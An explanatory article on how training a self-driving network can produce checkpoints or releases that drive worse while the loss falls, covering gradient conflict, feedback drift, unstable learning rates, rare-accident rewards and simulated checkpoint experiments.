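# Can training make a self-driving system more dangerous before it makes it better, and how do engineers catch it?

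## How a driving network learns, and three versions of the worry

A self-driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a human driver. In some cars, such as Waymo's robotaxis, nobody sits at the wheel. In others, such as privately owned Teslas running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a human has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, put the number of vehicles with Tesla's software at 1.3 million.

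Engineers have moved more and more of the driving decision out of hand-written rules and into neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers automatically in many small steps, and each step slightly changes how the car would drive. This raises the questions of whether the driving can become more dangerous before it gets better, and whether anyone on a real road would ever meet the dangerous version.

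### From camera images to a path

A driving network can take a short burst of video from four cameras and output a path for the car. The Alpamayo models, driving networks that the chip company NVIDIA publishes for other developers, have roughly this form. In an August 2026 overview, NVIDIA describes the output as 64 waypoints, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, each with a position and an orientation. Ordinary control software can then steer and brake the car to follow the path.

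The network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns images into a path. The smaller Alpamayo models have ten billion of them. A network with its weights filled in is a policy, which is a rule that turns what the car senses into what the car does. Changing the weights changes the policy, usually by too little for a passenger to notice.

Training normally begins with imitation learning, in which the policy copies recorded human driving. Engineers run the network on a recorded clip and compare its path with the one the human driver took. The loss is a number that measures the mismatch. For the camera network it could be the average distance, in metres, between the 64 predicted waypoints and the 64 places where the human-driven car actually was. Computing this over all the recordings at once would take too long, so the training software draws a batch, a small sample of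 clips, and averages the loss over those. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − *η* × (gradient of the batch loss)

Here *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software then draws another batch and repeats the update. Because the loss is an average, it can fall while the error on one kind of clip grows.

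The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment. A training run so produces a series of policies, and engineers don't have to use the last one. In its guide to AlpaGym, a toolkit for training driving networks in simulation, NVIDIA advises developers to use a run's records to select checkpoints and then test them on scenarios held back from training.

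Engineers can evaluate a checkpoint with an open-loop or a closed-loop test. An open-loop test compares the policy's outputs with a recording and never lets them alter what happens next. If the network's path drifts twenty centimetres towards the kerb, the next image still comes from where the human driver was. A closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, lets the policy's actions change what it meets next. After the same drift, the next image comes from twenty centimetres nearer the kerb, perhaps a view that the recordings never contained, and the error can grow. Open-loop tests can also miss how other traffic would react. In its introduction to the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA gives the example of a lane change in an open-loop replay, where the car in the next lane may continue along its recorded track as if nobody had moved in front of it.

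The same two networks can compare differently in the two tests. By NVIDIA's figures, Alpamayo 2 Super barely improves on its predecessor in the open-loop test, with an average path error of 0.911 metres against 0.916 (the metric takes the best of six attempts). In closed-loop simulation its score rises from 1.37 to 1.50, a gain of about nine per cent, although the margins NVIDIA gives for the two scores overlap. At Tesla, Elluswamy (2025) warned in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that a network trained on drivers' data can drive less well than its excellent open-loop results suggest.

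Reinforcement learning uses the closed loop during training. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, a program scores each drive with a reward, and the update makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. A sample reward in NVIDIA's guide adds 1 times the progress made, subtracts 10 for a collision and 5 for leaving the road, and subtracts a little for distance from the recorded path. The relative sizes of these terms matter. If a completed drive counts as one unit of progress, a policy that completes every drive but collides in one out of twenty averages about 0.5, while a policy that never pulls away averages zero or slightly less. Training with this reward would favour the policy that sometimes crashes over the one that stays parked, at least until it found a policy better than either. NVIDIA presents the formula as a deliberately simple start, to which developers should add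 terms for the failures they observe.

Customers finally receive a release, a fixed version of the driving software that a company sends to cars. Tesla numbers its releases. For example, Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), a page of release notes, records version 14.3.4 of Full Self-Driving on 15 June 2026.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who worry that training makes a car worse before it makes it better may have any of three things in mind.

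The checkpoint claim is that some checkpoints from a training run would drive dangerously if they controlled a car. This is hardly disputed for the very beginning of training, when the network's weights are random and it outputs meaningless paths. The more debatable version is that a policy that already drives well can get worse at something, such as handling cyclists, while its loss is still falling. To test this, engineers have to run successive checkpoints, preferably in a simulator, and count the failures. The loss curve can't show whether this has happened, because the loss comes from an open-loop comparison or from a reward that engineers had to simplify.

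The learning-car claim depends on the vehicle as well as on training, because it also requires the car to change its weights while driving. Such a car would use its intermediate policies on the road, and a bad one would stay in control until a later step repaired it. Such vehicles have existed. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes the first demonstration by Wayve, a British self-driving company, as a system that learned to drive in a day, with occasional corrections from a safety driver (a person in the test car who takes over when the system errs). Finding out whether anything on sale today works like that requires information about the products, which experiments on checkpoints can't provide.

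The release claim does not require the car itself to learn. A company trains a new version, finds that it drives better on average and sends it to the fleet. But the new version does badly in some situation that the old one handled well, which engineers call a regression. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy described a "whack-a-mole problem" in which fixing one thing breaks another. He wants a network large enough to avoid this and an evaluation good enough to catch any remaining regressions before they reach production. His account is evidence that a leading manufacturer treats regressions as a real engineering hazard, but it does not show how many get past the evaluation. Finding that out requires crash reports, recalls and comparisons between versions.

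One of these claims can be true while another is false. Someone could consistently believe that training runs are full of bad checkpoints, that no commercial car learns while it drives, and that fleets still suffer a regression every few months. They could also believe that late checkpoints improve almost without exception, but that letting a car learn while it drives would still be reckless because a single exception could kill someone.

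### Safe exploration, and the crashes at Tempe and Williston

AI researchers have an older name for this worry, safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated it as one of a handful of research problems and noted that it already had a sizeable literature. The paper argues that a reinforcement learning agent that only takes the action it currently rates best may never discover a better one, so it has to try actions that look worse to learn what they do. A bad choice loses a few points in a video game but can crash a robot helicopter. Common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid disaster, because they pick some actions at random or assume that untried actions are good. More sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan for a while, could do more harm than random actions, since a coherent bad plan can take the agent further into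 danger.

The risk from exploration, which the learning method takes on purpose, only partly overlaps with the worry about driving networks. A driving policy can also become dangerous without any exploration, when a gradient step on ordinary recordings changes its behaviour in a scene outside the batch. Banning experimental manoeuvres would not prevent that.

Several of the remedies proposed in the 2016 paper resemble current industry practice. One was to begin with expert demonstrations, so that the agent starts from a competent baseline and strays from it only within limits. Another was to explore in simulation. The paper also already described a problem close to the release claim: when a system goes through repeated cycles of learning and deployment, engineers have to update the policy safely using simulated drives that represent the world imperfectly.

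Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, apply the idea of safe exploration to public roads. They define it as minimising the harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process, and they include harm from collecting driving data. Uber hired test drivers to log thousands of miles, while Tesla gathered data from cars it had already sold. Raji and Dobbe argue that both methods put pedestrians and other drivers at risk so that a company can improve its software. They examine two fatal crashes. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, crashed into a truck near Williston, Florida, after the system failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she crossed outside a crosswalk.

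Raji and Dobbe are more interested in the protections around the software than in the software itself. These were unfinished products in what amounted to public testing, and in their words "They were *expected* to fail." The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigated both crashes, put much of the blame on factors other than the software. Uber's operator had been looking at a phone. Her managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the board cited an "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case, the board cited overreliance on automation and found that the car's monitoring of the driver's hands on the wheel did not keep him engaged.

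The two crashes are weaker evidence for the three claims than they may look. Raji and Dobbe do not argue that either car was changing its weights on the road, or that a recent update had made it worse. The cases do show that immature driving software has reached public roads and killed people, and that a human supervisor is a poor last line of defence when nobody monitors them. Anyone who proposes to test a doubtful checkpoint with a safety driver aboard has to account for the Tempe crash, which happened with a safety driver in the car.

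### What the companies say they do now

The usual account is that driving networks are now trained first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning in simulation. The leading companies' publications fit this account, though less closely than one might expect.

All of them start from recorded driving. Tesla draws on its customers' cars, and Elluswamy showed examples in which the car's software flagged a rare event worth training on while a person was driving manually. Wayve combines video from its test fleet with simulated data, according to Welsch's *AI that drives change* (2026), an article for Microsoft, which supplies Wayve's computing. In the article, a Wayve engineer compares this pre-training to the sixteen years a person spends learning how objects move before taking a driving lesson. Alpamayo 2 Super learned from roughly 115,000 hours of video. Waymo used to rely on high-quality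 manual driving, but its driverless miles now far exceed its manual ones, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). An automated critic flags poor driving in the driverless miles, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train on. The system increasingly learns from corrected versions of its own behaviour, so much depends on how good the corrections are.

Of the companies that run cars, Waymo is the most explicit about reinforcement learning. Its driving model collects rewards and penalties in a simulator, where the same critic evaluates it. Waymo (2026) built its latest simulated worlds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, and can produce matching camera and lidar data for a tornado or an elephant in the road. Tesla's release notes for version 14.3, reprinted by Electrek, list an upgraded "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage"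 of training but not where it takes place. Elluswamy's talks suggest it takes place in a simulator, since he presents Tesla's generated video worlds as a tool for both evaluation and closed-loop reinforcement learning. However, he only describes what the tool makes possible, without explaining the procedure used for any particular release.

NVIDIA uses the term "reinforcement learning" for two different things. In the training recipe for the first Alpamayo model, it improves the written reasoning that the network produces alongside its path, and makes the two consistent. In AlpaGym, it means learning from simulated drives. AlpaGym so far supports only the ten-billion-weight Alpamayo 1.5, and the *AlpaGym* project page describes it as in early development.

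Less public information is available about Wayve. Welsch's article does not mention reinforcement learning. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), an older position paper from the company, helps to explain the direction Wayve took after that first demonstration. It argued that learning from a policy's own driving was "extremely slow and costly", so research should concentrate on existing data. It also acknowledged that copying people may not carry a system past human performance, and that some form of driving reward would eventually be necessary.

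Outside the large companies, imitation may still dominate. *Raw2Drive*, by Yang, Jia and colleagues, calls it the mainstream method in both universities and industry, and describes reinforcement learning for networks that go straight from sensors to driving as an open problem because the training is so difficult. One public counterexample is *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, in which Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) used real driving data to build a simulator and trained a policy inside it. They then tested the policy in closed-loop simulation and in a real driver-assistance system. The paper's companion post reports that the work shipped in version 0.10 of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software.

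The network in the car often comes from a second training run rather than being a checkpoint of the big one. Waymo trains large "teacher" models and then distils them, which means training smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour quickly enough for a vehicle's computer. NVIDIA says its Alpamayo models are teachers for the data centre, "not in-vehicle runtimes". The student can go wrong during distillation in ways the teacher did not. Waymo adds a separate layer on board that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. That layer could block some of the dangerous paths the network might propose after a bad update, but Waymo describes it as AI-based too, so a bad update could presumably affect it as well.

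Most of what the four companies say in these posts, talks and articles suggests that the weights stay fixed once they are in the car, though none of them says so plainly. Waymo describes retraining its driver, testing it in simulation and deploying it only after a safety review, which would be pointless if the car altered its own weights between reviews. Tesla's notes tie changes in driving behaviour to numbered versions. Welsch writes that the computer in the boot of a Wayve car comes "pre-loaded" with the company's software, which doesn't rule out later changes. NVIDIA leaves the matter to the carmakers that build on its models. According to its guide, closed-loop training of the ten-billion-weight model does not fit on a single graphics processor, and the smallest setup described uses two with about 50 gigabytes of memory each. A distilled student would need less, so this practical obstacle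 to training in the car could shrink.

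## Why a step that lowers the loss can make driving worse

A small enough gradient step lowers the average loss over the clips used to compute it. It may still raise the loss on individual clips, and a lower loss does not guarantee better driving. The checkpoint claim depends on both of these facts.

### The average can fall while a rare case gets worse

Consider one clip, number *i*, and write gᵢ for the gradient of its own loss, a list with one entry per weight. The average of these lists over all the clips is g, and training moves the weights by −*η*g. As long as the step is small,

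change in the loss on clip *i* ≈ −*η* (gᵢ · g)

The dot product gᵢ · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the loss on the clip falls. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative, the two minus signs cancel, and the loss rises. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general form of the formula, with any small change in the weights in place of −*η*g, so the reasoning also covers training methods that rescale the gradient before applying it.

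Averaged over all the clips, the products equal g · g, a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so the average loss falls. Individual products can still be negative, just as a class's average mark can rise while one pupil's falls. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. According to the paper, such conflict should do the most harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is strongly curved. In driving data, common situations easily produce the larger gradient because they appear so much more often.

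Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. In training, 99 per cent of the clips show a common situation, with loss ½(2x + y − 1)², and 1 per cent show a rare one, perhaps a cyclist swerving round a pothole, with loss ½(y − x − 1)². Both losses are zero at x = 0, y = 1. At the start, the gradient of the common loss is (−2, −1) and the gradient of the rare loss is (1, −1), so increasing y would lower both losses, while increasing x would lower the common loss and raise the rare one. The weighted average of the two gradients is (−1.97, −1.00), and its dot product with the rare gradient is −1.97 + 1.00 = −0.97. With *η* = 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 0.097 in the rare loss after the first step. The exact rise is 0.102, because the formula leaves out curvature.

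| Step | Average loss | Common-case loss | Rare-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.128 | 0.602 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 0.701 |
| 50 | 0.006 | below 0.0001 | 0.602 |
| 100 | 0.005 | below 0.0001 | 0.502 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 | 0.020 |

An engineer who watched only the average loss would see it fall at every step, and by step 6 it is down more than 98 per cent. At that same step the rare-case loss peaks, 40 per cent above where it began. Training has raised x to 0.39, because that was the quickest way to fix the common case, and now has to bring it back to zero. The return is slow because only one clip in a hundred pushes x back towards zero. The rare-case loss gets back to 0.5 after about 100 steps and then tends to zero. A smaller learning rate would not prevent this rise, because even with tiny steps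 the rare-case loss would climb to almost 0.70, though it would take more steps to get there.

Real driving data are more lopsided than this. To build *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of difficult scenes, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual situations. An automatic filter selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept roughly 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of all the miles searched. If the rare case in the two-weight example had that share, its loss would peak at about 0.72 and take some 3,400 steps to return to 0.5. Each type of unusual situation is rarer still, because the 0.03 per cent includes construction zones, pedestrians, debris on the road and several other categories. Developers can reduce the effect by training on rare clips more often than they occur.

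The example also assumes that one set of weights can handle both cases. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) offers some support for this in models that predict how other road users will move. It retrained an existing predictor with a method that generates extra versions of rare scenes, and the rare-case results improved clearly without any addition to the network. The test used the same data as the training, so the result shows that the network has the capacity to handle rare cases, not that it would handle them on new roads. Still, it suggests that poor handling of rare cases can come from the training, as it does in the example, rather than from a network that is too small.

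Evidence on how often gradients conflict in practice comes from Mircea and colleagues, who trained language models with 14 to 472 million weights and measured how far the changes in loss on individual tokens (words or parts of words) cancelled out. On their scale, 0 means that all the losses move the same way and 1 means that improvements and deteriorations balance exactly. Early in training, the figure rose from 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, deteriorations make up 47.5 per cent of all the movement, so the overall loss falls only by the small difference between the two. These models were trained on text rather than driving, and a slightly worse guess at one token harms nobody.

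A robot that must balance and navigate at once is closer to a car. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) reports that the gradients for the two objectives agreed weakly on average, with a mean cosine of 0.211, but conflicted in 30.4 per cent of updates. When the robot was tilted only a little, the balance gradient was on average 36 times as large as the navigation gradient, so in a conflict the update would mostly favour balance unless the designers reweighted the two. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports the kind of result we would expect from such conflicts. After further training of its final layers, an agent that steers through gaps between obstacles passed more gaps in total, but with one type of obstacle it passed 21 of 40 cleanly, down from 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

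Whether training on one clip helps or hurts a network on another can change during a run, so engineers can't check this only once at the start. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied a small network as it learned the features of living things. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog example helped it with the sparrow. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made it worse at the sparrow. Retraining the network without the dog gave the same pattern. The study didn't test driving, but a driving network might similarly benefit at first from treating everything on two wheels alike, then be hindered by this once it has to tell a cyclist from a motorcyclist.

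### Small errors that feed back on themselves

The problems described so far show up in the loss if engineers look at the rare clips separately. But feedback can make a car dangerous even when the loss on every recorded clip looks harmless.

Suppose a car measures its offset from the lane centre ten times a second. Left alone, the offset grows by 5 per cent between measurements, and the policy's steering removes a fraction *k* of it, so that

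next offset = (1.05 − *k*) × present offset

The human expert has *k* = 0.10 and shrinks the offset by 5 per cent each time. One checkpoint steers too firmly, with *k* = 0.16, and another steers too gently, with *k* = 0.04. Both values differ from the expert's by 0.06. At an offset of 0.1 metres, each checkpoint's correction differs from the expert's by 6 millimetres, so the two have equal imitation losses.

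The two checkpoints drive very differently. The firm checkpoint multiplies the offset by 0.89 at each step, which brings the car back near the centre within two seconds. The gentle checkpoint multiplies it by 1.01, so an initial offset of 0.1 metres grows to 0.73 metres after 20 seconds and about 2 metres after 30. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, that puts the middle of the car over the line. The offset shrinks when *k* is above 0.05 and grows when it is below, but 0.05 has no special significance in the imitation loss.

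A real network might steer back proportionally harder when the car is well off centre. But recordings of good drivers would do little to teach it that, because good drivers are rarely 0.7 metres off centre. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) adds that human drivers are inconsistent, so a policy often can't match them closely, and the small errors that remain may build up over time.

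Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*. Let H be the number of decisions in a drive. Let the policy's error be zero at one reference state, such as the lane centre, and let *δ* limit how fast the error can grow as the car moves away from it. (The two checkpoints above have *δ* = 0.06.) They construct a smooth, predictable system in which the imitation loss is at most proportional to H*δ*², while the loss in actual performance can be at least proportional to H(e^(cH*δ*) − 1), for some positive constant c. Halving *δ* cuts the bound on the imitation loss to a quarter but only halves the exponent, and doubling the length of the drive restores the exponent. This is a worst case in a system built for the purpose, and other policies with equally small imitation losses perform well in the same system.

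Simulated driving fits this picture, though not conclusively. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several driving networks in 433 scenes that a simulator had reconstructed from real recordings. The networks that had not trained in closed loop failed by leaving the road or the route 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as they failed by causing a front collision. Sideways drift would produce such a ratio, but so would other faults. One of the networks, the shipped openpilot model, can't turn at intersections. The tests also show that open-loop and closed-loop scores can be only loosely related. The network with the best result on an open-loop benchmark, 93.7 points, scored zero in 217 of the 433 closed-loop scenes. Gao and colleagues' own network had only 88.5 points on the benchmark but scored zero in about 35 scenes. Their network had an advantage, because it had trained in closed loop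 on scenes from the same collection. Also, a comparison of different designs can only hint at how successive checkpoints of one design would compare.

### Steps that are too large or too noisy

The formula for a single clip assumed small steps. To see what happens with larger ones, take a loss with one weight *w* and a best value *w\**, of the form ½a(*w* − *w\**)². The number a is the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. One gradient step gives

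new distance from *w\** = (1 − *η*a) × old distance

When *ηa*, the learning rate times the curvature, is below 1, the weight approaches its best value from one side. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots that value but lands closer to it than before. Above 2, which means a learning rate greater than 2/*a*, each step lands further away. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20. A learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the distance by −0.8 at each step and training converges, while 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2 and training diverges. With many weights, the direction of greatest curvature sets the limit on the learning rate. In the two-weight example, that curvature is 4.95 and the limit is about 0.40, so the learning rate of 0.1 was well below it.

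A step size within the limit lowers the loss but can still make the driving worse. Suppose training adjusts the lane-keeping parameter *k* directly, with *η*a at about 1.86, so that each step multiplies the gap between *k* and the expert's value of 0.10 by −6/7. If *k* starts at 0.17, it is 0.04, 0.151 and 0.056 at the next three checkpoints. The imitation loss falls by 27 per cent at every step. Yet the policy, which keeps its lane at the start, drifts out of it after the first step and keeps it again after the second.

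Real networks don't stay inside the limit either. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) restates the classical result that the loss drops at every iteration if the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the greatest curvature along the path. But engineers don't know the curvature in advance, so they set the learning rate by trial and error. Cohen and colleagues found that training raises the curvature until it reaches the limit. In one run, they trained a small network to classify 5,000 images with a learning rate of 0.01. The curvature climbed to the limit of 200 (2/0.01), and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, then resumed its fall with further ups and downs. Across their experiments, the curvature generally hovered at or just above the limit. Learning rates small enough to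 prevent this made training impractically slow on standard image networks. The experiments computed each gradient from the whole dataset. Ordinary training uses small batches, and with those the curvature does not settle at any such value, so the finding only partly carries over.

These swings don't affect all examples equally. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, tracked the loss on individual images during training. They found small groups of images that shared a conspicuous feature but had different correct labels. For example, images with a blue sky usually showed a plane, but some showed something else. One training step strengthened the link between sky and planes, which lowered the loss on the plane images and raised it on the others, and the next step reversed this. As the swings grew, the overall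 loss hardly changed at first because the groups made up so little of the data, but eventually it jumped too. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw the same pattern in several image networks, in a text model and, with some differences, when they trained in small batches.

A driving equivalent might be a large pale surface straight ahead, which is sometimes a sign high above the road and sometimes the side of a trailer across it. If a network relied on the surface alone, one checkpoint might brake for signs and the next might drive on towards trailers, with almost the same overall loss. This is a guess by analogy, but it connects the conflict between gradients with the size of the step, because the conflicting groups lie along the direction in which the loss curves most.

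Training is noisy because each batch's gradient differs at random from the gradient over all the clips. Suppose each batch holds 128 clips, as in Gao and colleagues' training, drawn evenly from data in which 0.03 per cent of clips show the rare case. About 96 per cent of batches would then contain no rare clip, and any effect those steps had on the rare case would be a side effect of learning from other clips. A rare clip that did appear would make up 1/128 of its batch, about 26 times rare clips' share of the data, and would change the weights abruptly.

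Combined with feedback, such noise can matter a great deal even near the end of training. Block and colleagues measured large swings in performance between neighbouring checkpoints of simulated walking robots, and they attribute these swings to the noise. They explain the effect with a model that has a single weight and a cliff. The training loss is a smooth bowl around the best value of the weight. Performance is also good near that value, but beyond a small distance *ε* it drops to a very low level, −C, as when a walking robot overbalances or a wheel goes over the edge of the road. If the steps are noisy and the learning rate is too large in relation to *ε*, performance at the final weight is on average at least C/2 below the best, even if training started at the best value and the training loss stays low throughout. Shrinking the learning rate towards the end, or averaging the weights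 over many steps, greatly reduces the problem in this model.

### Accidents too rare to show in an average

Reinforcement learning lets an engineer penalise crashes directly, which imitating careful drivers doesn't allow. But training can still favour a step that causes more crashes if the car also completes enough extra drives. In NVIDIA's sample reward, one collision cancels ten completed drives. If a step lets the car complete one more drive in every 100, it adds 0.01 to the average reward. If the same step also causes one more collision in every 2,000 drives, it subtracts 0.005. The average still rises by 0.005, so training will favour the change.

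Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how large a penalty would be needed to make accidents rare. Let p be the probability of an accident in one drive, let an accident score −r, and let every other drive score between −1 and 1. Accidents then contribute −pr to the average score. If pr is much smaller than 1, the policy can gain more by finishing a few extra overtaking manoeuvres than it loses by crashing. To push the accident rate down to p, r therefore has to be much larger than 1/p. In their example, p is 10⁻⁹, so the penalty has to be well over a billion.

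But a large penalty makes the average reward almost impossible to estimate. Its variance, the usual measure of how widely the scores scatter, satisfies

variance of the reward ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

when r is large. With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, accidents should lower the average by 10. The variance is about 10¹¹, which corresponds to a typical scatter of some 316,000 around the average, although every drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1. A trial of a million drives would almost always contain no accident and suggest that accidents cost nothing. Very occasionally it would contain one, and the average would come out near −10,000. Neither result is anywhere near the truth. Estimating the average to within about 1 would take around 100 billion drives.

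This scatter also affects the gradient, because the method Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyse multiplies each drive's contribution by its reward. Nearly all the steps would come from drives without accidents and would teach the policy about progress and comfort. If such a step doubled the chance of an accident, its batch would contain no evidence of the change. If p is the probability of an accident on a drive, any method that learns by sampling whole drives needs at least 1/p drives, on average, to encounter one accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that no numerical trick would solve this, and proposed putting hard safety limits outside the learned part of the system.

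The argument is strongest when accidents are as rare in training as on the road. Engineers can make p larger in training by starting simulated drives two seconds before a likely collision, or by using a reward that penalises near misses, which are far more frequent than crashes. These methods help with dangers that engineers have thought of or that the simulator can generate, but leave other dangers as rare as before.

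Because crashes are rare, bad checkpoints are also hard to detect in testing. If one checkpoint crashes once in 10,000 drives and the next crashes twice as often, there is about a three-in-four chance that neither will crash in a trial of 1,000 drives each.

### From possible to common

So a training checkpoint can have a lower loss than the one before it and still drive worse. Several findings are reasons for caution in estimating how often this happens.

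Gradients for different cases don't always conflict. As *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) points out, gradients drawn at random in a space with very many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so a step for one case would hardly affect another. Real gradients aren't random, but they may point in similar directions, since a network that learns to keep its lane in light traffic has learned something useful for heavy traffic too. In the two-weight example, the conflict depends on the form of the rare-case loss. If that loss is changed from ½(y − x − 1)² to ½(y + x − 1)², the best weights stay the same, but the rare-case loss falls from the first step.

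*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) recorded the share of conflicting gradients throughout training and found that it did not track performance well. The damage from feedback also varies. Block and colleagues found much milder swings between checkpoints for some simulated bodies than for others, and they report that an independent check with a two-dimensional simulated quadcopter found the swings harmless. A car that tends to straighten up by itself leaves more room for error than one near the limit of control.

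A higher loss on rare clips does not necessarily mean a crash. A path 30 centimetres further from the recorded one may pass a cyclist too closely or give her more space, and the loss could be the same for both. Most importantly, a checkpoint made worse by these mechanisms does not reach a car unless engineers put it there. In the two-weight example, the worst moment comes at step 6 of a run that eventually handles both cases, and engineers would have had no reason to stop at that step.

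## What experiments found when checkpoints were driven

Simple arithmetic gave the worst training step in the two-weight example, but engineers can find a real network's worst step only by testing. The most thorough experiment used simulated walking robots. Most of the driving experiments tested checkpoints thousands of steps apart or only one checkpoint from each run.

### Walking robots tested after every step

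Block and colleagues made the imitation task as easy as they could, so that any remaining problems would have to come from the training procedure. An expert network first learned to control a simulated body by reinforcement learning. The researchers then recorded 1,000 of its runs, each 1,000 time steps long, and trained a second network to copy its actions. Only the starting position in the simulation was random. The second network had the same kind of architecture as the expert, so it was capable of matching the expert's behavior. There were enough recordings to rule out overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples but does badly on new ones.

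The main experiments used a two-legged walker. Every 5,000 gradient steps, Block and colleagues let the network control the walker for a full run and added up the reward, which is high if the walker keeps moving forward without falling. The imitation error fell smoothly during training, while the reward swung sharply. They then repeated the test after every step from 40,000 to 50,000 and still found large changes from one step to the next.

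Researchers also took a checkpoint that walked well and moved its weights slightly along the gradients of two random batches, which are directions training could have taken. The average reward over 20 runs varied erratically with these small changes, while the imitation error changed almost linearly. Checkpoints with nearly the same weights could therefore walk well or badly, and the imitation error did not show which would do which.

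Block and colleagues tried 278 variations. The swings persisted when they made the network deeper, replaced it with a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) or added standard safeguards against overfitting. Cutting the data to a tenth made the swings worse, but even an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations did not eliminate them. Making batches 16 times as large reduced the swings, as did cutting the learning rate early, but both changes slowed training considerably.

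A running average of the weights over many steps worked best and removed most of the swings. With suitable settings it never hurt performance, though an average that started too early or changed too rarely could hold back progress or fail altogether. The swings also shrank towards the end of training, as the learning rate approached zero. Keeping the last checkpoint would therefore be less risky than picking one from the middle of training because its loss was low.

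These robots walk, with no camera images to interpret, no traffic and no lane to keep. An error that topples a two-legged walker might move a car only a few centimetres sideways. A simulated humanoid with more joints than the walker was among the robots with milder swings, so complexity alone does not predict the swings.

The kind of demonstration may also matter. In a small informal trial, Block and colleagues used demonstrations in which the expert had to recover from disturbances, and the swings shrank significantly. Some driving datasets contain such recoveries, and training in a simulator produces them constantly. A driving network might therefore swing less than the walker did, but only tests on driving networks can show whether it does.

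### Imitation networks in CARLA

The closest counterpart in driving is *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018). The team worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with towns, traffic and weather. They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images and let each one drive at 11 points during training, from 2,000 to 500,000 batches, which gave 495 checkpoints. The networks controlled only the steering, while an expert program set the speed. Each test was 25 trips to a destination.

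The steering error on recordings was a poor guide to how many trips a checkpoint completed. The linear correlation between the two was 0.39, so the error accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in success. This figure excludes the half of the checkpoints with the largest errors. Excluding them tends to lower the correlation, but it is realistic because engineers would not consider those checkpoints for release.

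The correlation was weak partly because the recordings showed only good driving from a forward-facing camera. It rose to 0.54 with disturbances added to the recorded steering, and reached 0.77 with recordings from three cameras, two of them angled to the sides. This fits the feedback problem in the lane-keeping example.

Two networks had similar average prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trips. Codevilla and colleagues also tested how well prediction error worked for choosing between networks trained with different settings. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in only 6 of 12 comparisons. Choosing by how often the error was large relative to the required steering identified the best driver in 10.

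Codevilla and colleagues tested every network 11 times, but they plotted the checkpoints as clouds of points rather than as a curve for each run, so the plots don't show whether any network got worse before it got better. Even a curve would have been hard to read, because with 25 trips per test, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has one of about 14. Two networks with almost identical errors had success rates of 36 and 56 per cent, a difference of five trips that could easily be luck. The tests were also at least 2,000 batches apart, and 100,000 apart late in training, so they could not have caught the step-to-step swings that Block and colleagues found.

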